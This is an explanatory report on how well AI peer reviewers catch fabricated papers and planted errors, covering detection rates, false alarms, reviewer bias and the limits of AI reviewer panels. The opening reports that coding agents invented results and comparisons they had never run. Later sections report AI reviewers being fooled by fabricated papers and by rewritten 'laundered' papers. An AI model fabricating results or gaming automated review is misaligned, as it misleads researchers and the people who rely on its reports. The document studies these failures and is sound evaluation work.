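Kimi Code invented results or reported comparisons it had never run, even though nobody had told these agents to fabricate anything. Fabrication is therefore a risk even when a system has the means to do the work, though the rates vary greatly between agents. Some mismatches between the text and the code are milder, such as a setting with a different value in each.

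The text-only reviewer accepted very few of Kimi Code's papers, possibly because it detected the fabrication. But those papers were also the shortest, averaging less than one figure each, and the reviewer may have rejected them for being thin. Codex was by far the most truthful of the three agents, yet the reviewer accepted its papers less than a third as often as Claude Code's. Codex openly described many of its papers as small pilot studies. Acceptance seems to have depended on how substantial a paper looked, and little on whether its results were real. Zhang and colleagues don't compare truthful and untruthful papers by the same agent, which would be the clearest evidence.

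In a second round, the three agents reviewed all the papers with access to the code and logs. Average scores fell by about 0.85 points for papers by Claude Code and Kimi Code, and by 0.42 for papers by Codex. Stricter reviewing would explain a general fall in scores, but not why the fall was smallest for Codex, the most truthful agent.

If ICLR accepts 32% of its submissions, the Stanford reviewer would accept about 60% of them, far more than it accepted from any of the agents. In *BadScientist*, by contrast, GPT-5's invented papers did at least as well with the reviewers as real submissions did. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different reviewers and pass marks, but the difference makes sense. An agent that runs its experiments has to write about what happened, including small samples and failed ideas, while a system that invents its results can describe a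 large, successful study on any topic.

### Whether newer reviewers would do better

Newer models have surpassed all three that Jiang and colleagues used as reviewers, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current models. The indirect evidence on how they would perform is mixed.

Some current models are strict reviewers. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, asked four models to review 200 articles that leading journals had published that year. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of the reviews, although the rate for individual models ranged from 17.5% to 100%. A request for major revision is less severe than a rejection, but at least some of these models would probably be stricter than o4-mini. However, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that AI reviewers inflated scores, missed errors that the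 researchers had verified, and described figures they had not been given.

False alarms may have become less common. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), judges examined the criticisms that nine AI reviewers made of unaltered papers. For six of the reviewers, the judges found fewer than 10% of the criticisms of machine-learning papers clearly false. This isn't comparable with o3's 45%, which is a share of papers wrongly labelled as fabricated, rather than a share of criticisms. If a reviewer makes ten criticisms of every paper and 10% are false, it makes an average of one false criticism per paper.

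The models that write the papers have improved too. GPT-5 is as dated as the models that reviewed its work, and a current model could probably invent more consistent results. Better reviewers will catch more of the contradictions and implausible claims in a paper, but there will be fewer to catch when a better model wrote it.

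## How many planted errors AI reviewers find

A fabricated paper may contain no errors that a reader could identify. Planted errors make a more controlled test because the researchers know which errors are there. In recent studies, the best systems mostly found 60% to 80% of the planted errors, and the worst found almost none.

### How the method works

Most of the studies follow the same steps:

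1. The researchers collect papers that they presume to be mostly sound, usually published articles or preprints.
2. They insert errors, normally with a language model's help, and try to confirm that each one really is an error.
3. An AI reviewer reads the altered paper without knowing that anyone has altered it.
4. A judge, usually another language model, compares the review with the list of errors and decides which ones the reviewer found.

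The detection rate depends on the errors and the judge as well as on the reviewer. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) had one model write the errors and a second discard any that looked like typos or weren't wrong. They then checked 40 of the remaining errors by hand and judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not errors, so even a perfect reviewer might not have scored 100%.

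Judges make mistakes too. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's o3 as the judge. o3 recognised about 87% of the cases where the paper's AI reviewer had caught the error, so the reported detection rates are probably a little low.

A detection rate doesn't account for the accuracy of the reviewer's other comments or for its verdict on the paper. Missing a planted error also isn't always a failure. For example, some of the planted errors in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* are typos, which a sensible referee might leave to a copy editor.

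### What the studies found

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The errors came from a list of 62 types, ranging from statistical mistakes to conclusions that generalise too far. The models found almost all the errors in the first set, so Litvak made them subtler, partly by deleting text instead of changing it. On the final set, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found 71 of the 100 errors and the commercial service Reviewer3 found 30. Refine.ink, another commercial service, found 57 at about $50 a paper, compared with 30 cents for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's score partly reflects the difficulty Litvak chose, because Litvak adjusted the test until the models stopped doing well.

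Hamroun planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 articles from journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The weakest of the four models tested found 17.0% of the flaws and the strongest found 60.5%. The same models recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of their reviews of the unaltered articles, so their verdicts are a poor guide to whether they found a flaw. One model recommended major revision or rejection every time, so counting those verdicts as detections would credit it with catching every flawed article.

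Nguyen and colleagues used papers from eight fields, including genomics, econometrics and particle physics. Their best result, 71.6%, came from GPT-5.5 running inside OpenAIReview, an open-source program from a University of Chicago lab that has no connection with OpenAI. The program reads a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary of definitions and claims so it can detect when a later passage contradicts an earlier one.

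For *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They tested twelve systems, including their own, Skepthical.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* has the lowest results among studies of general-purpose models. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 submissions to ICLR 2026. Two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral Large, found 12.1% of the errors on average, and 22.2% when prompted to cross-check each submission's claims.

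| Study | Papers | Lowest detection rate | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 10 in psychology | 30% | 71% |
| Hamroun | 200 in general science, life science and medicine | 17.0% | 60.5% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 24 in eight fields | 12.3% | 71.6% |
| *Auditing AI peer reviewers* | 15 in astrophysics | 1.1% | 70.6% |
| *Auditing AI peer reviewers* | 15 in machine learning | 1.7% | 81.1% |
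| *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* | 55 in machine learning | 6% | 25% |

The rows aren't directly comparable because each study planted different errors and tested different systems. The range within each row is more informative because every reviewer in that row reviewed the same papers. Human reviewers also miss many errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which reviewers for a medical journal found an average of two of eight planted weaknesses.

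### The model and the prompt

The choice of model accounts for much of the spread. Zubeldia and colleagues gave three leading models the same one-sentence request for a referee report, then repeated the test with 978 lines of detailed instructions:

| Model | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, detailed | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
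| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

Gemini found about one error in nine with the short prompt and half of the errors in the machine-learning papers with the long one, so it could have found many of the errors it missed at first. A model asked for a referee report may write a few paragraphs on the paper's general strengths and weaknesses, as many human referees do, without going through the equations.

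Two small open models trained specifically for reviewing found less than 3% of the errors in either field, even though they had been trained on machine-learning papers. This training evidently didn't make up for the models' weakness.

The prompt also affects whether a model uses its tools. Zubeldia and colleagues ran Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, an agent that can write and run programs. With the one-sentence prompt, it read each astrophysics paper without running any scripts and found 28.8% of the errors. With the detailed instructions, it wrote 21 scripts to check calculations and found 61.0%. But it never fetched any of the cited papers, although it had access to them. Skepthical, which has to fetch the cited papers, found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 26.7% for Claude Code.

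That advantage disappeared in machine learning. Several systems found nearly 60% of the citation errors without opening the cited papers, probably because the models already knew the literature. Some of these errors credited a well-known method to the wrong paper, a mistake that can be spotted with general knowledge alone. An AI reviewer may therefore do worse in a field it knows less well, even if the papers are no harder.

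Much shorter instructions can help too. In a verification prompt, Alharbi told the models to compare the numbers in the abstract with the tables, and the claims about figures with the figures. Detection nearly doubled, but the models still missed 78% of the errors. Alharbi used this prompt only on papers with planted errors, so the experiment doesn't show whether the prompt also produces more false alarms. It may, since o3 wrongly labelled many honest papers as fabricated when Jiang and colleagues told it to look for fabrication.

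### The number of comments

A reviewer that makes more comments has more chances to mention a planted error. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 found the most errors and also made 512 comments, or about 51 per paper. Reviewer3 found the fewest and made about 12 or 13 per paper. Measured by the share of comments that matched a planted error, the order is nearly reversed:

| Reviewer | Errors found | Comments | Errors found per 100 comments |
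|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with thinking | 52 | 227 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 21 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 24 |

This doesn't make Reviewer3 the better reviewer. The other comments may point to real problems that the papers had before Litvak altered them, but nobody checked whether they do. Still, ranking reviewers by errors found favors those that write long lists of comments, while services like Reviewer3 aim to give an author a short list of priorities. Nguyen and colleagues suggest the same explanation for Reviewer3's 26.5% in their own test.

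GPT-5.5 made fewer comments with high reasoning than without, but it still found five more errors, a difference small enough to be chance.

### Which errors are hardest to find

Serious errors are generally easier to find than minor ones. Teo and colleagues, most of whom work at Sakana AI, tested this on 257 conference papers. They mapped each paper's argument as a network, with its main claims at the centre and supporting details further out, and used a language model to plant 1,164 contradictions at different distances from the main claims. They ran their own system four times on each paper because two of the older systems they compared it with combine three or four reviews. A contradiction counted as found if any review mentioned it.

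The researchers' own system found more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, and a smaller share the further the contradictions were from those claims. Its rate for main claims was about four times that of the next best system, which found less than a fifth of these most serious contradictions. The other systems included the 2024 reviewer from The AI Scientist. The comparison somewhat favors the new system, because it used Claude while the older ones used OpenAI models. When the researchers put Claude into one of the older systems, its detection rate rose considerably but stayed below the new system's.

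But an error's importance isn't the only thing that matters. The best configuration in Nguyen and colleagues' test found these shares of each type:

- 85.2% of errors in experimental design or analysis, such as reversed cause and effect
- 83.3% of false claims
- 70.0% of faulty reasoning
- 47.3% of small mathematical edits, such as a flipped sign or a wrong subscript.

A changed subscript may affect a whole proof, but it alters only one character and is easy to miss. Some of these edits may also have been harmless, since the doubtful cases in the hand check were concentrated among changed numbers and empirical claims. The figure for reasoning is uncertain for a different reason: all the rates that Nguyen and colleagues report for reasoning errors in their main comparison are multiples of 10%, which suggests there were only about ten such errors. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty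 Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2026) altered the research logic of papers and reached a more pessimistic conclusion, although their work dates from 2025 and the models have improved since.

In Alharbi's results, Pixtral Large found about two-thirds of the invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" improvement with a p-value of 0.08, while Qwen found 28% or less. Neither model detected any of the sentences that reversed the direction of a trend, even though the tables still showed the correct direction.

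Pixtral may have had an advantage, since it also proposed the planted errors and judged the reviews, including its own. Alharbi rechecked 63 of its judgments by hand and agreed with 92%. This suggests the judging was reliable, but it doesn't test whether Pixtral more easily spots errors it proposed.

### Figures

One might expect a reviewer to find more errors when it can see the figures. In Alharbi's experiment it found fewer:

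| Model and prompt | Detection rate, text only | Detection rate, text and figures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, ordinary prompt | 11% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, told to verify | 22% | 16% |
| Pixtral Large, ordinary prompt | 18% | 14% |
| Pixtral Large, told to verify | 25% | 25% |

Review scores also rose when the models had the figures, by 0.5 to 0.9 points out of 10 for Qwen and by 0.1 to 0.2 for Pixtral. Perhaps the images drew the models' attention away from the text, or made the papers look more professional, but the experiment doesn't test either explanation. Nine of the errors were false descriptions of a figure, which a reviewer could disprove only by looking at the figure. Neither model reliably caught any of them by checking the image.

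These are weak models by current standards, so the result may not hold for newer ones. Teo and colleagues' system reads the PDF with its figures and did well, but they didn't test it without the figures. The evidence doesn't show that figures are harmful in general, but giving a model the figures doesn't guarantee that it will check them. The developers of The AI Scientist likewise saw no improvement from a reviewer that could look at plots.

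### When the error is a missing sentence

Across all their reviews, the systems found 93 of Litvak's 100 planted errors. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper.

In one case, Litvak removed the statements that the researchers had preregistered their study (published their plan before collecting data) and had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Such omissions weaken a paper's evidence. For example, if researchers report that a short breathing exercise improved people's mood, with a p-value of 0.03, and state that they measured nothing else, the result is decent evidence. Without that statement, they might also have measured sleep, stress, concentration and four other things, and left out those that showed no effect. With eight unrelated measures and no real effect, the chance of at least one "significant"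 result rises from 5% to about 34%.

Deleting a disclosure leaves every remaining sentence true and consistent with the others, so a reviewer has to know that the disclosure ought to be there and ask about it. By contrast, if an error changes the sample size in the abstract from 120 to 210, a reviewer can find it by comparing the abstract with the table, which still gives 120.

Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would certainly ask whether any measures went unreported. That may be optimistic about human reviewers. Many honest papers don't say whether they report every measure, so the omission is a gap but doesn't prove wrongdoing. Still, the question takes almost no effort to ask, and an AI reviewer with a checklist could put it to every author.

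Litvak doesn't report how many of the 100 errors were deletions, so their overall detection rate is unknown. The deletions included a calculation that a meta-analysis requires and the explanation of how the researchers had computed their main measure. Litvak also cites AbsenceBench, an earlier test in which models did badly at identifying what someone had cut from a document, even when given both versions.

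Most of the other benchmarks focus on false or contradictory statements. Nguyen and colleagues' scoring rules largely exclude deletions, because a reviewer gets credit only if it quotes the altered passage. But papers by AI scientist systems conceal failed attempts by omitting them, usually without any intent to deceive. A paper that reports the best of ten variants and leaves out the other nine has the same kind of gap as the psychology paper.

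### False alarms

Litvak acknowledges not measuring precision, as do Nguyen and colleagues. To measure it for GPT-5.5 in Litvak's test alone, experts would have had to check more than 400 comments that didn't match a planted error.

Nguyen and colleagues have indirect evidence on false positives from a public version of OpenAIReview, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Users voted on 690 of the 27,587 comments they saw, and 407 of the votes were positive. A language model sorted the 283 negative votes by likely reason and attributed 109 to false positives and 49 to trivial nitpicks. These votes can't give a false-positive rate, because they cover only 2.5% of comments and come from authors who may not welcome criticism. They do suggest that false positives are users' main complaint.

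*Auditing AI peer reviewers* has the best data on precision because Zubeldia and colleagues also had every system review the unaltered papers. With the detailed prompt, GPT-5.5 made 69 checkable criticisms of the 15 machine-learning papers, and nine were clearly false, which is less than one per paper. The same reviewer found 81.1% of the planted errors. If results are similar on more papers, such a reviewer would be useful to most authors.

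AI reviewers' criticisms of mathematics deserve more caution than their general criticisms. Across the leading systems, 67% of the mathematical criticisms of machine-learning papers were false, compared with 3% of the general criticisms in the two fields. However, the researchers checked the mathematical criticisms with a component of Skepthical, their own reviewer. This probably favours Skepthical, because its criticisms had already passed the same kind of check. Any mistakes by that component would also make the other systems look worse than they are.

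Another way to reduce misses is to make a reviewer harsher, but a harsher reviewer can also reject more sound work. *SoundnessBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge research proposals, reports that models given an aggressive prompt rejected an average of 63.8% of the sound proposals. The figure was only slightly lower, at 61.3%, for the proposals that human reviewers had most clearly supported.

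### Newer models and the weight of a flaw

The newest models with results on planted flaws are Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, both since superseded. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026), a study partly by Anthropic researchers, tested them on experiment plans instead of whole papers. The team reconstructed plans from highly rated machine-learning papers and made a second version of each plan with one flaw, such as an unfair comparison or a measure that didn't fit the claim. The typical edit changed 2% of the text. Models compared the two versions twice, with the order switched, and had to choose the sounder one each time.

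Opus 5 chose correctly in both orders for 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs, where guessing would give 25%. Fable 5 scored 79.6% on the pairs it agreed to judge. These scores understate how well the models did, because Ebadian and colleagues had removed pairs that other models found easy. Human checks also suggest that only about 86% of the flaws were valid, so an ideal judge would probably have scored around 90%.

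But a reviewer normally sees one paper, not a sound and a flawed version side by side. When the models scored each plan separately, Opus 5 gave the sound version the higher score in 68.8% of pairs (counting ties as half), where guessing would give 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was second, at 67.6%, although it had found few errors when Zubeldia and colleagues asked for an ordinary referee report. This is further evidence that a model's reviews can fall well short of its ability to judge research.

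The models often noticed the flaw but didn't give it enough weight. Opus 4.6 sometimes chose correctly when the plans were shown in one order, then chose the flawed plan when the order was reversed. In 92% of these cases, its explanation for the correct choice identified the planted flaw. In other cases, models excused a flaw because it was common practice or because the plan openly disclosed it. One model acknowledged that a plan leaked information but preferred that plan for being explicit about it. This resembles a concern-acceptance conflict, except that the doubts are about method rather than honesty.

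The models chose better when they were told that one of the two plans contained a flaw, and better still when they were told the type of flaw. A conference can't tell the models the type of flaw in a paper whose flaws nobody knows, but it could run a separate check for each common type.

### Errors that nobody planted

A planted error is usually added to a consistent paper, so the rest of the text may still contradict it. But when someone makes a real mistake early in a project, they base the rest of the paper on it, so there may be no contradiction to find.

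SPOT (2025) was an early attempt to test models on real errors. It contains 91 errors from 83 papers, according to *PaperAudit-Bench* (2026), a collection of papers with planted errors. Ebadian and colleagues explain that SPOT draws on published papers that were later corrected or retracted.

Another set comes from Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, who proposed using language models to check manuscripts for errors instead of writing full reviews. It consists of papers that their authors withdrew from the preprint site arXiv, with the authors' stated reasons. Teo and colleagues ran their system and three older ones on this set:

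| Reviewer | Found the stated error | Raised a similar problem |
|---|---|---|
| Teo and colleagues' system | 16.1% | 26.1% |
| The AI Scientist's 2024 reviewer | 9.0% | 13.7% |
| AgentReview | 5.7% | 18.5% |
| LLM-Review | 2.4% | 5.2% |

The best system found more than 70% of the most serious planted contradictions, but only about one in six of the real errors that had led authors to withdraw their papers. Part of the gap arises because most of the withdrawn papers are in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the systems were built for machine learning. The scoring is also imprecise. For example, one author wrote only that Lemma 9 had a flaw, and the AI reviewer wrote that the proof of Lemmas 7 and 9 was not convincing. This is a miss under the strict count and a success under the lenient one, and either is defensible.

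*SoundnessBench* shows a similar contrast for a newer model. The researchers took 100 sound proposals and replaced their datasets and measures with ones from an unrelated field, which made the experiments useless for testing the hypothesis. GPT-5.4 approved 77% of the original proposals and 1% of the altered ones. Yet the models were still too uncritical of proposals with subtler, naturally occurring weaknesses.

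Varga (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, reports a more encouraging result. Varga gave six models a published paper that reported 99% accuracy in recognising human gestures. Its data came from only six people, and the researchers had apparently split individual video frames at random, so the same people appeared in both the training and the test data. All six models identified the problem. But Varga had asked them whether the results were free from data leakage, which told them what to look for, and didn't include a sound paper for comparison. The result shows that models can recognise this flaw from the text when asked, but not that they would raise it in an ordinary review.

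Mathematicians have found many real errors with AI. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich describes an AI search for counterexamples to statements in arXiv mathematics papers. Among 656 papers from before August 2026, about 6% had an error that required reworking a central claim, and another 30% had one that was easy to fix. The search's detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many errors the papers contain in total. But a mathematician can check a counterexample, which makes it stronger evidence than a reviewer's general doubt.

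Only two of 137 papers (1.5%) from August and September 2026 had a major error. Gehrunger says many colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them. This may explain the drop, though the newer papers may also differ in other ways.

### Errors made by AI scientist systems

The papers in these tests are mostly or entirely human-written, and language models wrote most of the planted errors. Nguyen and colleagues warn that models may be especially good at noticing the kinds of mistakes that other models plant, which would inflate detection rates. Some planted errors also read awkwardly, which could make them easier to spot. When Teo and colleagues had people rate 50 of their planted contradictions, 34% didn't fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences.

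Some errors that the AI Scientist made in its workshop paper resemble planted ones. The paper credited a type of neural network to a 2016 textbook instead of the network's inventors. Zubeldia and colleagues planted similar citation errors, and the best reviewers found about 60% of those in machine-learning papers. The workshop paper also reported an accuracy of 84% beside a plot that stopped at about 40%. Alharbi planted mismatches of this kind, and the two models seldom caught them. Sakana's own Automated Reviewer could not have caught the one in the workshop paper because it doesn't see plots.

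These benchmarks include nothing like the paper's two worst flaws. Most of its test questions also appeared in its training data, and its code applied the penalty to the wrong part of the network. Some researchers exclude such flaws on purpose to keep the test fair. Alharbi made sure that evidence against each planted error remained in the paper, and Ebadian and colleagues kept only flaws that a model could detect from the plan and its research context. A reviewer with an 80% detection rate on such a test caught 80% of the errors that a reader could have found. The rate doesn't cover flaws that only the code or logs would reveal.

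## What adding more AI reviewers does and does not fix

Most of the detection rates above are for a single AI reviewer. Getting several reviews is cheap. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) reports 23,652 AI reviews at a total cost of about $1,380, or 5.8 cents each. Many systems already combine reviews. The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer reviews every paper five times, and Agents4Science averaged the scores of three models. How much this helps depends on why a single review would have been wrong.

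### Three sources of error

Suppose a paper deserves 5 out of 10 and an AI reviewer gives it 7. The extra two points could come from any of these sources, or from a mixture:

| Source of error | Example | Effect of rerunning the same model | Effect of adding different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation | The model gives 7 today and 6 tomorrow | Averages out | Averages out |
| One model's bias | The model scores almost every paper too high | None | Cancels only if other models lean the other way |
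| Errors shared across models | Every model overlooks the same data leak | None | None |

### Random variation

Researchers measure random variation by giving a model the same paper repeatedly. In a University of Auckland study from October 2026, Zongrui Yang and colleagues had several models each review 200 ICLR papers ten times, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. Voss (2026) reports in *56.5% Score Drift* that the most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30%.

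Ten identical scores in a row is a strict test, though Voss presents this as a basic failure. A model that gave each paper its usual score 94.5% of the time would produce ten identical scores for only about 57% of papers (0.945¹⁰). That calculation assumes all papers are equally easy to score. If some are clear-cut and others borderline, the model gives the borderline ones their usual score less than 94.5% of the time. The variation was still small. Depending on the model, all ten scores were within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of the papers.

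One point in the score can decide a borderline paper, so averaging a few runs is worth the few cents it costs. The random part of the error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so four runs halve it. But the benefit may be small, since *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports that rerunning a model moved few papers across the acceptance threshold. Verdicts also shifted between versions of a model, and rerunning a single version cannot correct for that.

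An AI judge can give repeatable verdicts without giving good ones, for example by rejecting everything. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), two AI judges each graded 52 research submissions four times. GPT-6-Astra gave the same overall grade every time to 86.5% of them, and Claude Opus 5.5 to 57.7%. Yet Opus was slightly more consistent on the individual questions behind the grades. A submission had to satisfy every question in a group to pass that group, so one changed answer could change the grade. Opus more often changed answers that decided the outcome, while GPT-6-Astra more often changed answers on submissions that had already failed for another reason. GPT-6-Astra was perfectly consistent on some of the later decisions partly because it failed every submission before that point.

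### Lenient and harsh models

*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* has a clear example of a reviewer that is steady and far too generous. Six models reviewed the same 150 papers, and these four were the most lenient of those with reported averages when the papers carried a statement that the authors had used no AI:

| Model | Average rating | Papers rated "weak accept" or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 8.43 | 99% |
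| Gemini Flash | 8.08 | 96% |
| Gemini Pro | 7.73 | 99% |
| Gemini Argon | 6.60 | 80% |

Jev, the cheapest of the six models, was also the most repeatable. When the researchers asked it for a rating alone, its two ratings of a paper differed only 5% of the time. Averaging a thousand runs of Jev would give a very precise score, but nearly every paper would still pass. For comparison, ICLR 2026 accepted 27.4% of its valid submissions.

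The average squared error of a score is the square of the bias plus the variance. Averaging scores reduces the variance but not the bias. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that averaging repeated runs reduced the noise but didn't make the reviewer any better at recognising papers that should be rejected. That test used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, and showed it only abstracts, but the arithmetic above applies to any model.

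Some AI reviewers are harsh. Judging by the overall figures from Hamroun's test, three of the four models usually recommended major revision or rejection for published articles. One did so every time, and the middle two must have done so 92.5% of the time on average.

Mixing models can cancel some bias, but only by luck, because the result depends on which models are in the panel. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) had two models review the same five AI-written papers, twice each. Gemini 4 Argon gave them an average of 5.4 and Muse Wonder an average of 4.1. Argon gave one paper a 6 and recommended minor revision, while Muse gave it a 4 and recommended rejection or major revision. With a pass mark of 5, that paper would have passed with Argon and failed with Muse. However, the two models broadly agreed about the papers' strengths and weaknesses. Both rated correctness highest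 and marked the papers down for novelty, generality and clarity.

When a model is too generous by a constant amount, the remedy is to measure the bias on papers with known outcomes and raise the pass mark, as Jiang and colleagues did for the fabricated papers in *BadScientist*. This works less well if the model gives almost every paper the same score, and the format of the question may then matter more than the number of reviewers. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* compared ratings with percentiles, which place a paper relative to others. Given one paper that ICLR 2026 had accepted and one it had rejected, GPT-6.1 Sol ranked the accepted paper higher 66% of the time by percentile and 49% by rating, where chance is 50%. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 72% and 51%.

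### A preference for AI-written text

A higher pass mark can't correct a bias that favours some papers over others. If AI reviewers favour AI-written text, this matters a great deal for AI scientist systems, because a language model writes all of their papers.

*LLM-REVal* (2025) simulated peer review, with one AI agent writing and revising papers and another reviewing them. The AI reviewers gave AI-written papers systematically higher scores than human-written ones, and a comparison with human judgments suggested that the higher scores were undeserved. But a simulation like this can't easily isolate the effect of wording, because AI-written and human-written papers also differ in content.

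Rewriting an existing paper is a cleaner test. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), presented at ICML, reports that AI reviewers' scores could rise significantly after a language model rewrote a paper, which the researchers call paper laundering. The rewriting involved no new experiments, so the gain presumably came from presentation. Some of it may be legitimate, since reviewers are supposed to reward clear writing, but an AI scientist system could rewrite its papers this way with almost no effort.

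In Zhang and colleagues' test, the AI reviewer accepted coding agents' papers less often than human-written ones, but many of the agents' papers were thin or described small pilot studies. A preference for AI-written prose could still have raised their scores without making up for the weak content. Most likely, AI-style writing helps a paper when the science is about equal, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

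Agreement with human scores isn't enough to show that an AI reviewer judges papers well. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for 504 ICLR 2026 papers were closer to the human average than a single human reviewer's scores were. The researchers point out that a reviewer can agree this closely and still have systematic biases about language. A reviewer could also do well on their measure by giving every paper a middling score, which would seldom be far from the average.

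### What a correlated reviewer is worth

The value of a panel depends on how much its members' mistakes overlap. Let s be the typical size (standard deviation) of one reviewer's error, and r the correlation between any two reviewers' errors. The value of r is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when all the reviewers make the same error. For simplicity, assume s and r are the same throughout the panel.

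To find the variance of the average of n scores, add the n individual variances, s² each, and the covariances of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs, r·s² each. Then divide by n²:

Variance of the average = s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For eight reviewers with a correlation of 0.3, this is s²(1 + 7 × 0.3) / 8, or about 0.39s². Independent reviewers would reach the same variance with a panel of 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The other 5.4 reviewers add nothing to the precision of the score. The same calculation gives these values for other panels:

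| Reviewers in the panel | Worth at r = 0 | Worth at r = 0.1 | Worth at r = 0.3 | Worth at r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 8 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

If the correlation r between reviewers is above zero, a panel of any size is worth at most 1/r independent reviewers. At r = 0.3, going from eight reviewers to a hundred adds the equivalent of less than one independent reviewer. The formula also leaves out any bias that all the reviewers share on every paper, so a panel of uniformly generous models is worse than the table suggests.

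If most of a model's error is the same each time it runs, the correlation between its runs is close to 1. This may be why five reviews improved the Automated Reviewer's balanced accuracy only slightly, by less than the margin of error.

Using models from different companies should reduce the correlation between reviewers' errors, but perhaps not by much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models, and on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with three equally tempting wrong answers, unrelated errors would match only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and designs differed. The models were mostly answering test questions rather than reviewing papers, but if the same holds for reviewing, choosing the strongest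 models for a panel would improve each reviewer while making their errors overlap more.

AI reviewers also share some reading habits. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) found that GPT and Claude models drew about half or more of their listed weaknesses from the appendix, compared with 8.4% for human reviewers. The human reviews came from ICLR 2021 to 2024 and the AI reviews from ICLR 2027 submissions, so longer appendices in recent papers could explain some of the difference. A panel of several such models would concentrate on the same part of the paper. The habit could be useful on a panel that also includes people, since human reviewers often skip the appendix. The clearest contradiction in Sakana's workshop paper was in its appendix, and neither published review mentioned it.

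When AI reviewers share a large error, their average score does not reveal it. *Research Analysis*, a personal analysis of scores at a venue for AI-written papers, describes a paper that averaged 6.0 from the AI reviewers on a scale from 1 to 6, so every one of them must have given it the top score. A human reviewer gave it a 2 because its benchmark was flawed. The human could be wrong, but nothing in the AI scores indicated that the paper needed checking.

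### The guarantee in *BadScientist*

Jiang and colleagues gave their panel of three AI reviewers a mathematical guarantee, and the panel still accepted most of the fabricated papers in the most successful set. The guarantee is a concentration bound, an upper limit on the probability that an average lies far from its expected value. For M reviewers with equal weights and scores between a and b, it is:

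P(wrong decision) ≤ exp(−Mγ² / (2σ² + ⅔(b − a)γ))

Here σ² is the random variance of one review, and γ is the distance between the panel's expected score and the pass mark. The limit falls exponentially as the panel size M grows. With scores from 1 to 10, and with σ and γ both equal to 1, the limit is exp(−M/8), which is 69% for three reviewers, 37% for eight and 2% for thirty.

A 69% limit is high, but actual error rates can be much lower, as they were when Jiang and colleagues simulated 5,000 papers with one to three reviewers. Going from one reviewer to three also cut the random variance to about a third, as expected when errors are independent.

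The problem is that the bound defines a wrong decision as one that differs from the decision the panel's expected score would give, whatever the quality of the paper. The expected score is the average the panel would reach if it reviewed the same paper endlessly. Suppose a fabricated paper has an expected score of 7.5, the pass mark is 7 and the random error of one review is about 1 point. A single review would reject the paper about 31% of the time by luck, an average of nine independent reviews about 7% of the time, and an average of 25 less than 1% of the time. The larger panel is more reliable by the bound's definition, even though it accepts the fabricated paper almost every time.

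The bound also assumes that the reviewers are independent. This is reasonable for random variation, because separate runs of a model involve separate chance events, but not for errors measured against a paper's real quality, because several models can overlook the same invented table. The bound doesn't cover these shared errors because they are already part of the expected score.

Jiang and colleagues also show that the bound is tightest when each reviewer's weight is inversely proportional to its variance, so the most consistent reviewers count most. This rule could give a large weight to Jev, which passes 99% of papers. The mathematics is correct, as Jiang and colleagues emphasise, but they acknowledge that the integrity checks still failed. The method protects a panel against random variation, which was probably the panel's smallest problem.

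### Eight models worth about three people

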